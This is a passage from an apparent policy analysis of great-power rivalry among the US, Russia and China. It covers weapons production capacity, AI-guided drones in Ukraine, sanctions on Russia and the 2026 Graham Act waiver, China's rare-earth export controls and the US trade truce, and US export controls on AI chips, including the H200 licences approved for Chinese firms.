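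These figures are for merchant ships. Asia Times quotes a 2024 Congressional Research Service report for the popular claim that China can build 230 times as much shipping as the United States, but most of that capacity is also for merchant ships. The gap in warships is smaller. The same report puts the Chinese fleet at 370 ships and submarines, and the US Navy has just under 300, though its vessels are larger on average.

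| Product | Russia | United States | China | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer shells | 3.4 million in 2025 (estimate) | About 480,000 a year, mid-2025 | No reliable public figure | Two to four years |
| Long-range missiles | Up to 65 Iskander-M, about 29 Kalibr and a planned 80 or more Kh-101 a month, autumn 2026 (estimates) | Nearly 500 JASSM and under 200 Tomahawk a year | No reliable public figure | Three to five years |
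| Long-range attack drones | Up to 10,000 a month with decoys, autumn 2026 (estimate) | Small numbers of LUCAS | No reliable public figure | One to three years |
| Merchant ships, 2025 | A very small share of world output | Effectively none | More than 53% of world output | Decades |

China publishes no output data for these weapons, which is a serious gap. American officials have estimated that China acquires high-end weapons five to six times faster than the United States (Jones 2023, *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared*), but that figure comes from a rival and is several years old.

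China also has a huge civilian industry that it could partly convert to war production. CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships* shows that workers at Shanghai's Jiangnan yard fitted out China's newest aircraft carrier in a dry dock that had earlier held a container ship for the French company CMA CGM. Civilian plants make the motors, batteries and cameras that small drones need, and the Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones.

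Other weapons need plants that have no civilian equivalent. A car factory cannot cast a solid rocket motor or produce military explosives, and a commercial shipyard cannot supply a destroyer's radar or train its crew. Even in the Second World War, when the United States converted industry on a vast scale, Ford took about three years after breaking ground at its Willow Run plant in 1941 to reach an output of one bomber an hour. China's lead in manufacturing therefore helps most with drones and ship hulls, and least with interceptors.

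### Suppliers, truces and self-reliance

A government's capacity to produce weapons could affect its choice of partners. A government short of arms may look for a supplier, one that cannot win a long war may want a truce, and one with spare capacity may feel able to do without partners.

Russia's choice of partners since 2022 is consistent with its need for weapons. As its stockpiles ran down, it turned to Iran for drones and to North Korea for shells, missiles and soldiers. Russia signed its defence treaty with North Korea only after the first arms deliveries. China sold Russia components but, officially, no weapons.

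An arms supplier can also withhold deliveries to influence its buyer's diplomacy. Ukrainian military intelligence said on 26 November 2026 that North Korea had suspended deliveries of shells and KN-23 missiles because a Russian official had offered to help ease tension between the two Koreas. Reuters, which reported the claim in *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia*, could not verify it, and Putin had received a close aide of Kim Jong Un the week before. If the report is true, Russia's need for shells limits its policy towards South Korea, an American ally.

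Washington responded to its shortage by putting its own orders ahead of its partners'. It has reportedly told Japan that 400 Tomahawks may arrive late, and Switzerland has threatened to buy another system because its Patriots are delayed. For ships, however, Washington needs foreign suppliers. China, South Korea and a few other Asian economies built 91% of the world's new tonnage in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. The United States can hardly rely on China for a fleet meant to deter China, so it has turned to South Korea, which promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding in a 2025 trade deal. This ties Washington more closely to an old ally and makes a bloc with Beijing less likely.

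The best evidence that weapons shortages can encourage truces comes from the Iran war. The New York Times reported in July that Trump had shelved plans to escalate partly because interceptors were running low (Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026)). A week later he called off another set of strikes. CNN's sources said his commanders had raised the shortage again, but a senior official said the main reason was Gulf governments' fear that Iran would hit their energy plants. The shortage was probably one cause among several.

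It is harder to show that shortages explain Trump's friendliness towards Xi, because the trade truce dates from October 2025, four months before the Iran war began. But the shortage gives Washington a reason to avoid a crisis. According to Defense One's (2026) account of a Heritage Foundation report, the Pentagon has less than 10% of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China. In older war games described in CSIS's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment*, the United States ran out of some long-range missiles in less than a week of fighting over Taiwan. If the shortage restrains American policy, the restraint should weaken around 2030, when the new factories are due to reach full output and stocks should have recovered. An understanding with Beijing that depends on the shortage may therefore not last long.

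Russia does not fit the prediction. It kept attacking in 2023 and 2024 while it was rationing shells, because it could buy them abroad. A shortage seems to push a government towards a truce only when no supplier can make up for it. Putin refused Trump's ceasefire proposal in August 2025, when Russian output was far above its pre-war level.

China's arms imports fell by 64% between 2015–19 and 2020–24, according to SIPRI, as it replaced Russian engines and aircraft with its own. This reduced dependence on foreign arms helps explain why Beijing can refuse a formal alliance and bargain hard over gas. China keeps its partnership with Russia for reasons of geography and diplomacy instead.

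China's shipbuilding capacity also depends on foreign customers. Foreign companies, many of them from countries allied with the United States, buy 75% of the ships built at yards that also serve the Chinese navy, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*. Without those orders, China would have to pay for the spare capacity itself, so even with the world's largest shipbuilding industry, it has reason not to frighten its customers' countries into a hostile bloc.

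### Drones that guide themselves

In Ukraine, AI has mattered most in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. With machine guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and a small onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, though the same hardware could support weapons that select targets without human input.

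Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If so, 10,000 guided drones would hit as many targets as 35,000 to 80,000 unguided ones. In the depletion formula, this is equivalent to cutting *u* to between a third and an eighth of its value. The figures came from Ukrainian developers and users, so they probably describe good conditions. Both armies have also found a cheaper way to counter jamming, a drone that trails a thin fibre-optic cable.

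Guided drones run on modest chips. In mid-2025 Ukrainian officials said they had found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and cameras, in a Russian Geran-type drone. Around the same time Auterion won a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or about $1,500 each. Each weapon needs only one such computer, so controls on data-centre chips do little to stop guided drones. Sanctions on small components are hard to enforce because resellers handle them by the million.

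Machine guidance also reduces the number of pilots needed, since a pilot otherwise has to fly each drone to the end of its flight. This matters for Russia's fast-growing army, which is setting up nearly 190 unmanned-systems battalions, according to Estonian intelligence findings summarised by ComplexDiscovery.

AI is a much weaker substitute for numbers in the weapons that the United States is short of. Patriot and THAAD interceptors already guide themselves, and CSIS sees no good alternative to them against ballistic missiles. Cheap guided interceptors can shoot down drones, which saves Patriot and THAAD for ballistic missiles. For ground attack, cheap drones can replace some expensive missiles. For the $2.6 million price of one JASSM, the United States could buy 74 LUCAS drones, which together carry about three times the explosive payload. But each LUCAS carries only 40 pounds, too little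 to break a bunker that a 1,000-pound warhead would destroy. Better software would also do little to speed up a rocket motor plant.

### Is production capacity overrated?

There are good reasons to think so, and nuclear weapons are the most important. A war between any two of the three powers might end, or turn nuclear, within weeks. A short war makes *T* small in the formula, so nearly everything an army fires comes from its stock. Leaders who expect a short war would care more about missiles already in place than about factories. They could be wrong, because the war in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years despite Russian nuclear threats. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and NATO has kept its troops out.

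Geography also reduces the value of production capacity. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to bring weapons across the Pacific, so missiles stored in Virginia would be of little use in the first week. Its warships also cannot yet reload their missile tubes at sea. China would fight close to home, but its large shipyards are on the coast, within reach of American submarines and bombers. Even undamaged yards would mostly do repairs, because a large warship takes years to build.

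The financial argument is that a country with money and friends can buy the weapons it cannot make, while one with factories but little money eventually runs short of everything else. Russia's arms industry is growing as its civilian industries contract (bne IntelliNews' *Estonia warns of rising Russian pressure and global power shifts*). Estonian intelligence expected the risk of economic and social instability to rise in 2026, though it thought complete collapse highly unlikely (Estonian World's *Foreign intelligence*). Shells are a small part of the burden, as Russia's entire 2025 output of them cost about 1 trillion roubles, or $12.6 billion.

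Ukraine is the best evidence for this argument. Russia makes about seven times as many rounds as Ukraine needs, yet its advances in 2026 were down by two-thirds from 2024, according to Axe. Drones explain part of this, as do shells and money from Ukraine's partners. Those partners had to make or find the shells, so Ukraine's survival still depended on production. It shows that a country can rely on its partners' capacity for as long as they are willing to provide it.

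## Sanctions and trade restrictions

Since 2014 Western governments have tried to stop Russia from buying what its arms factories need, and since 2022 they have also tried to cut the income that pays for those purchases. China faces tariffs and export controls rather than sanctions on this scale, and it has responded with export controls of its own. Governments also bargain with these measures, because they can offer to lift the ones they imposed.

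### How sanctions work

The simplest tool is the asset freeze. The owner keeps legal title to the money or property but cannot use it, because banks must refuse the owner's orders. In early 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Export bans forbid companies to sell listed goods to Russia, including microchips, machine tools and other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments have also cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. These banks can still make payments, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

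The G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian oil to reduce Russia's earnings while keeping its oil on the market, since a sudden loss of supply would have raised prices for everyone. Since December 2022, their firms have been allowed to ship or insure Russian crude bound for other countries only if the buyer pays no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel. The EU lowered its own cap to $47.60 in September 2025.

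Suppose the market price of oil is $80 a barrel and the cap on Russian oil is $60. Russia can accept $60, or it can hire a tanker with no Western owner or insurer and charge $80. Evasion is more profitable as long as it adds less than $20 a barrel to Russia's costs, so Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners. The cap can never cost Russia more than evasion does, and evasion becomes more attractive when oil prices rise, as they did during the Iran war.

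Secondary sanctions penalize firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned state. A foreign bank should drop its Russian customers once the profit it makes from them is less than its expected loss from the risk that Washington shuts it out of the dollar system. A hypothetical bank that earns $1 million from Russian customers and $100 million from customers who need dollars should drop the Russian customers once that risk exceeds 1%. This is why large Chinese banks became so cautious in 2024. Some of the trade moved to small banks near the Russian border, which had few dollar customers and so had much less to lose.

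### A microchip's route into a Russian drone

The Orlan-10 is a small Russian drone that finds targets for artillery. In December 2022 Reuters, the Russian investigative outlet iStories and RUSI used customs and financial records to trace the Western parts inside it. RUSI published its share of the work as *The Orlan Complex* (2022). The route for American chips ran as follows:

1. Companies such as Analog Devices and Texas Instruments sell chips through distributors all over the world.
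2. Asia Pacific Links, a trading company in Hong Kong, obtains some of them.
3. It ships them to SMT-iLogic, an importer in St Petersburg.
4. SMT-iLogic supplies the Special Technology Centre, which makes the Orlan-10 in the same city and has been under American sanctions since 2016.

From March to September 2022, the first seven months after the new export bans, the Hong Kong company sent SMT-iLogic parts worth about $5.2 million, up from about $2.3 million in the same months of 2021. Three American manufacturers, Analog Devices (about $1.8 million), Texas Instruments (about $640,000) and Xilinx (about $240,000), made about half of the 2022 shipments by value. The records track goods between companies, not individual chips, so they cannot prove how a particular chip reached a particular drone.

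Closing one route achieves little, because a new dealer can open within weeks. The same investigation found a company in Istanbul that registered in March 2022 and shipped at least $20 million of computer parts to Russia that year.

China has since become Russia's main supplier of dual-use goods. In April 2024 American officials said that about 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics and 70% of its imported machine tools came from China. These goods include Chinese products and Western ones that Chinese dealers resell. The Chinese government says that it arms neither side in the war in Ukraine and controls its dual-use exports.

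The bans still raise Russia's costs. Researchers at the Bank of Finland calculated in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the prices of export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for buyers elsewhere. A fixed Russian budget therefore buys about 53% as much as before. This matters for expensive machine tools, but very little for a chip that costs a few dollars and goes into a million-dollar missile. American senators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since their sanctions bill of July 2026 named machine tools, nitrocellulose for propellant and military fibre-optic cable among the goods that foreign firms should not sell to Russian arms makers.

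### What sanctions did to Russia's economy

The Russian economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022, although the IMF had forecast in April of that year that it would shrink by 8.5%. It then grew by more than 4% in both 2023 and 2024. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025, when the government's oil and gas income fell by about a quarter. To contain inflation, the central bank held its interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025, which made borrowing very expensive for civilian firms. In 2026 the Iran war pushed up the oil price, and Interfax reported that Russia's trade surplus for January to September was 13.2% larger than a year earlier.

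Economists disagree about what these numbers mean. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and colleagues at Yale argued in the summer of 2022 that sanctions and the departure of foreign companies were crippling Russia. By their count, the departing companies had revenue equal to about 40% of Russian GDP. James Galbraith, of the University of Texas, argued the opposite in *The Gift of Sanctions* (2023). When Western firms left, Russian firms took over their customers and often their factories. Galbraith thought the Russian government could hardly have arranged such protection from foreign competition by itself.

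Russia's economy did not collapse as forecast, but the growth figures make it look healthier than it is. Military spending drove much of the growth in 2023 and 2024, and GDP includes shells fired in Ukraine just as it includes tractors. The effect of sanctions is also hard to separate from that of the war, which took hundreds of thousands of men out of civilian work.

The effect is clearer in single industries. Russian factories made about two-thirds fewer cars in 2022 than in 2021 because Western and Japanese manufacturers left and parts stopped arriving. Within two years, Chinese brands had taken about half of the Russian market for new cars.

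### Did sanctions push Russia towards China?

Western sanctions arguably made Russia dependent on China by removing its alternatives. Before 2022 the EU was Russia's largest trading partner, and German or Italian firms could supply most of the machines that Russia bought. Once sanctions removed these competitors, China could charge more for its exports and pay less for Russian gas. The yuan replaced the dollar in Moscow because the dollar was no longer available. Some in Washington now want to undo this dependence.

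The opposing case is that China and Russia were already converging before the sanctions. They signed their friendship treaty in 2001, settled the last of their border disputes in 2008, and opened an oil pipeline from Siberia to China in 2011. They were vetoing Western resolutions on Syria together before Russia took Crimea. Trade between them also fell after the first Western sanctions, from about $95 billion in 2014 to $68 billion in 2015, mainly because oil became cheaper.

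Both arguments are partly right. The political partnership between Russia and China is older than the sanctions and rests on a shared view of the United States, so lifting sanctions would probably not end it. Russia's economic dependence on China grew mostly after 2022, and sanctions best explain its size. Lifting them would therefore weaken trade ties first, but slowly, because Russian factories that have installed Chinese machines will need Chinese parts for years.

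Secondary sanctions, however, have made Chinese banks and exporters more reluctant to deal with Russia just as it came to need them more.

### Relief as a bargaining offer

An offer of sanctions relief matters to Moscow only if Washington can deliver it and the relief is likely to last. The offers of September 2026 were weak by this standard. The American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner proposed investment in Russian oil and titanium, the return of American airlines to Russian airspace, and new sales of pipeline gas to Europe, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *The United States sets aside trade deals with Russia* (2026). Washington cannot deliver the gas sales, because European governments decide whose gas they buy. Kushner and others also discussed finding an American investor for the Nord Stream pipelines to Germany, according to Antena 3's *Donald Trump shelves the idea of doing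 business with Putin's Russia*, but only one line is usable without complicated repairs.

The Kremlin sounded interested at first. By the November talks in Abu Dhabi, Russian negotiators had made clear that they did not want such deals, officials told the Financial Times. Moscow expected a general settlement to bring sanctions relief anyway, after which private companies could return on their own, so it saw no reason to make concessions for the deals. It still wanted all of the Donbas. On 25 November the newspaper reported that Washington had set the proposals aside. An American official disputed this, saying that economic cooperation was still part of the talks, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump's 'Art of the Deal' Strategy Backfires* (2026).

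### Who can lift what

Until September 2026 American sanctions on Russia rested almost entirely on executive orders, which a president can revoke at will, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) pointed out. A 2017 law, whose text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires the president to report to Congress before granting certain kinds of relief and then to wait, normally for 30 days, while Congress reviews it. In June 2026 a congressman proposed, in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, extending this review to the main order behind the sanctions imposed since 2021, so the review apparently did not cover that order before.

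Congress then passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, named after a Republican senator who had championed it and died in July. The version introduced in the Senate that month, the *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026*, would keep the existing executive-order sanctions in force. To end them, the president would have to certify that Russia had stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine's government accepted. Congress would then have 30 days to object. The bill would still let the president waive its new penalties, and the Treasury could issue general licences, which exempt a whole class of transactions.

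| Measure | Who can ease it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New penalties in the 2026 Act | The president | A certificate to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |
| Earlier sanctions under executive orders | The Treasury by licence; the president in full | For full removal, under the July bill, a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts, an end to the fighting and a 30-day review |
| US ban on importing Russian energy (2022) | The president, unless Congress objects | A certificate and a 90-day wait |
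| EU trade and banking sanctions | All 27 EU governments | Unanimity to lift them early; one refusal to renew them every six months ends them |
| Russian reserves frozen in the EU | EU governments | A weighted majority, under a decision of December 2025 |

Russia's frozen reserves are the largest part of the sanctions that Washington does not control. The EU holds about €210 billion, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Until December 2025, any one member state could have released the money by refusing to renew the freeze. EU governments then used emergency economic powers to freeze it indefinitely. They could not agree to lend it to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared that Russia would sue, so they jointly borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. The American 28-point plan of November 2025 would have put $100 billion of frozen Russian assets into American-led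 rebuilding in Ukraine and given the United States half the profits. European governments objected to this use of money they held.

The White House can give Russia sanctions relief quickly, but a later president could cancel it just as quickly, so a Western oil company is unlikely to invest billions in Russia on the basis of a waiver. Lasting relief requires Congress to stay passive, Ukraine to accept the terms and European governments to agree.

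### The Graham Act and its waiver

The White House supported the bill when it was before the Senate. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated 7 August, called the tariff powers "crucial to incentivizing a resolution" of the war. The Senate passed the bill 86 to 11, the House passed it 262 to 159, and Trump signed it on 18 September.

The Act mainly targeted Russia's customers. It provided for tariffs of up to 100% on all goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil and gas, including China and India, if they knowingly made new purchases. Russian goods faced tariffs of up to 500%. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) found the wording loose in several places. For example, the law set no minimum tariff on Russian goods, and it was unclear whether purchases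 by private companies counted as purchases by a country. Trump could probably have complied with token measures.

On 16 October, two days before the penalties were due to begin, Trump waived nearly all of them. The waiver has no end date, though he can reinstate the penalties without a vote, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Waives Key Penalties in Lindsey Graham's Russia Law* (2026). The order gave no reasons, but a White House spokeswoman said that applying the sanctions then would hinder peace talks, according to the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Critics included Republican senators such as Thom Tillis, who called the decision "beyond irresponsible" (CBS News' *Trump faces bipartisan backlash over waiving Russia sanctions*).

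Fuel prices are another possible explanation. A week earlier, with congressional elections approaching, Trump had announced that Putin would supply diesel to American and world markets, and his administration paused sanctions on Russian diesel exports until April 2027. The first shipment was to be 300,000 tonnes, just over half a day of American diesel use according to CBS News. The later shipments Trump announced would bring the total to 1.8 million tonnes, or a little over three days' use. The 2022 import ban also appears to cover diesel, so it is unclear how much of this could legally have gone to the United States.

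The diesel deal followed an established pattern in which Washington eased sanctions to get cheaper fuel and Russia conceded nothing on Ukraine in return. In March 2026 the administration suspended sanctions on Russian oil at sea because the Iran war was raising prices. It let the waiver lapse twice, renewed it days later each time, and ended it on 17 June, according to NTD's *US Allows Waiver on Russian Seaborne Oil to Lapse* (2026). A Russian foreign ministry official told Sputnik in early November that the new law would not change Moscow's position. He would have said this whether or not it was true, and after the waiver nobody could test the claim.

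The waiver also suited China. If Trump had used the law at full strength against Russia, he would have put a 100% tariff on Chinese goods because China buys Russian oil. That tariff would almost certainly have ended the trade truce between the United States and China.

The EU moved in the opposite direction. On 12 October its foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the largest single expansion since the full-scale invasion. More than half had links to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). The EU also criticised Washington's decisions and appealed for solidarity (Kommersant's *EU approves 22nd package of sanctions in defiance of Donald Trump*, 2026). The European Commission's proposals for this 22nd package would also cut 60 more Russian banks off from SWIFT, list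 70 more tankers, and forbid European firms to build or repair Russian refineries (BNT's *22nd package of sanctions against Russia*). It is less clear how many of these proposals the governments have accepted.

By the last week of November neither Washington nor Moscow had announced any new step on sanctions since the Shenzhen summit.

### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need in small amounts, above all for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. Many countries have deposits, but separating the metals from one another is difficult and dirty. China does 91% of this refining worldwide and makes 94% of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a blog post that draws on market analysts.

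China used this position much as the United States uses its control of advanced chips. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can approve an order from a carmaker, delay one from an arms company, and ask each applicant who the final user is. Some American and European car plants had to stop production within weeks.

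In October 2025 Beijing added five more metals to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products that contained as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, even when one foreign company sold them to another. Washington had long applied a similar rule to foreign goods made with American technology.

### The truce and its deadlines

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response, but he and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans annually. The United States cut some of its tariffs and shelved a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. China's April 2025 licensing requirements stayed in force, so Chinese officials could still decide how quickly American factories got magnets.

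The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, announced an extension to 10 January 2027. China matched it on 9 November by prolonging its pause on the October rules (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China had also suspended a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, all of which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. On 24 November, three days before that ban was due to return, it extended the suspension.

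Nobody had announced an extension beyond January by then. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives them one more chance before the deadline. They also have a larger deal to discuss, which includes reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times).

Bessent said that China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). That pledge is worth $17 billion, and Washington has also complained of delays in rare earth deliveries (Finance.ua's *US and China extend trade truce to 2027*). The farm complaint is easy to check against trade statistics, but the rare earth complaint is harder to prove because a slow licence may be due to policy or paperwork.

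### Peace or pause

If losing a supply costs a country *c* a month and finding a substitute takes *m* months, a cut-off costs it roughly *c* × *m*. Each government can currently impose a large cost on the other, which is the best argument that the truce will hold. In 2025 each saw what the other could do, and both stepped back within weeks.

But each is also working to reduce *m*. The United States is paying for mines and magnet plants, and China is building its own chip industry. Success on either side would make a cut-off easier to endure and the truce less necessary. Restricting supplies speeds up these efforts. After Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2021 and 2022, European governments replaced most of its pipeline gas.

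The United States will probably be slow to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China restricted sales to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and built up reserves, but still took over a decade to cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Trump said in Manila in November that the United States would catch up with China within ten months, which is very unlikely. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai who used to advise China's foreign ministry, said that the Americans could not end their dependence in two months and would be back to ask for magnets.

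American leverage from tariffs is also legally vulnerable. Several US states and companies are challenging Trump's tariffs in court, and judges have already struck one down, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese officials face no comparable risk when they withhold a licence.

The truce looks much more like a pause than a lasting peace, but the two governments could renew it for years because ending it now would do both too much harm. They extended it by two months, although Chinese negotiators wanted longer and the American trade representative said that Washington had first considered three to six months. A magnet plant or a chip factory takes years to build, so companies in both countries have to plan as if the truce will fail. Every plant they build on that assumption makes a break less harmful.

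## Chip export controls and access to computing power

American controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines are the counterpart of China's licences for rare earths. The American controls largely determine how much computing power Chinese and Russian developers can buy or rent. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed China to buy much better chips than before, but in November 2026 it made the best chips harder for Chinese companies to rent abroad.

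### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP) so that it can ban exports of the best ones and allow the rest. TPP is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since January 2026 the Bureau has also set a threshold for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches numbers from its memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained AI model.

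The figures below are rounded from the makers' specifications, except for Huawei's chip, where they are outside estimates.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | American policy on sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
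| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3,200 | No licence needed, as Huawei is Chinese |

TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, outside the normal reach of American law, but the foreign direct product rule extends that reach to goods made abroad with American technology. The factories use American machines and design software, so if one makes a chip above the threshold for a Chinese customer, the rule treats the chip as an American export and the factory needs an American licence. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing the machines, spare parts and software it cannot work without. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the chip stays under American control even after another company builds it into a foreign-made server.

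The rule works only if the chipmaker knows who its customer is. In 2025 CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC through companies that hid the real buyer.

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip applies to the Bureau for a licence, and other departments can object. Officials almost always refuse if the policy is a "presumption of denial", and weigh each sale if it is "case-by-case review". The Bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and companies need a licence to sell them even many ordinary American goods.

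Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly but have a deeper effect, because they limit what China can make for itself. ASML has never sold China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended American controls over foreign-made machines.

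The United States still depends on allied governments to enforce much of its chip export controls. Japan and the Netherlands license exports of their own companies' machines, and the 2024 US rule exempted countries with comparable controls. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist in June 2025. These controls are costly for allied governments, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

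### From October 2022 to the H200

The Biden administration introduced the modern controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. The first threshold combined processing power with the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China the H800, which was otherwise very similar to its best chip. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 was just below one of the new cut-offs, 2,400. The H20 was weak at training models but good at running them, because it kept fast memory.

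In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed that decision in July and then asked for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was more reluctant about the sales than Washington. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

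In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for access to China.

The detailed terms followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second to case-by-case review, for buyers in China and Macau only. To qualify, the seller has to show that:

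- American customers will not wait longer for their chips as a result, and factories will not divert capacity from them;
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers and will keep barred users from reaching the chips over the internet;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples of the chips inside the United States.

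The testing condition also lets the US government collect revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff on a chip that arrives from Taiwan to be tested.

Russia got none of this. The United States still reviews applications to sell it the same chips under a presumption of denial, and suppliers selling to Chinese buyers must list any remote users based in Russia.

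### What 879,868 chips would allow

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish them. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

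Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its January rule had added significant security conditions.

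The Chinese buyers may have influenced those conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on a draft and then passed their edits to American officials on a call, according to the committee's summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether officials accepted any of them. The Commerce Department called such consultation longstanding practice.

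For comparison, Colossus in Memphis, the largest known AI supercomputer in early 2025, had about 200,000 chips. The table uses the assumption from the earlier training-run example that each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

| Chips | Clusters of 200,000 | Time for a run of 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (Alibaba) | 0.4 | 31 days |
| 150,000 (Tencent) | 0.75 | 15 days |
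| 200,000 (Colossus, early 2025) | 1 | 12 days |
| 879,868 (all approved) | 4.4 | 2.6 days |
| 3.4 million (all requested) | 17 | 16 hours |

The first two rows are more realistic than the last two, which are theoretical because competing companies would not pool their chips. Tencent could use its full allowance to finish a training run of this size in about two weeks, or one ten times larger in about five months. Chinese companies would also use many of the chips to serve customers instead of training models.

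The gap with American companies would narrow but not close. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the processing power of an H200, so all 879,868 chips would equal roughly 390,000 Blackwells, or about two clusters of 200,000. Nvidia is already selling the generation after Blackwell.

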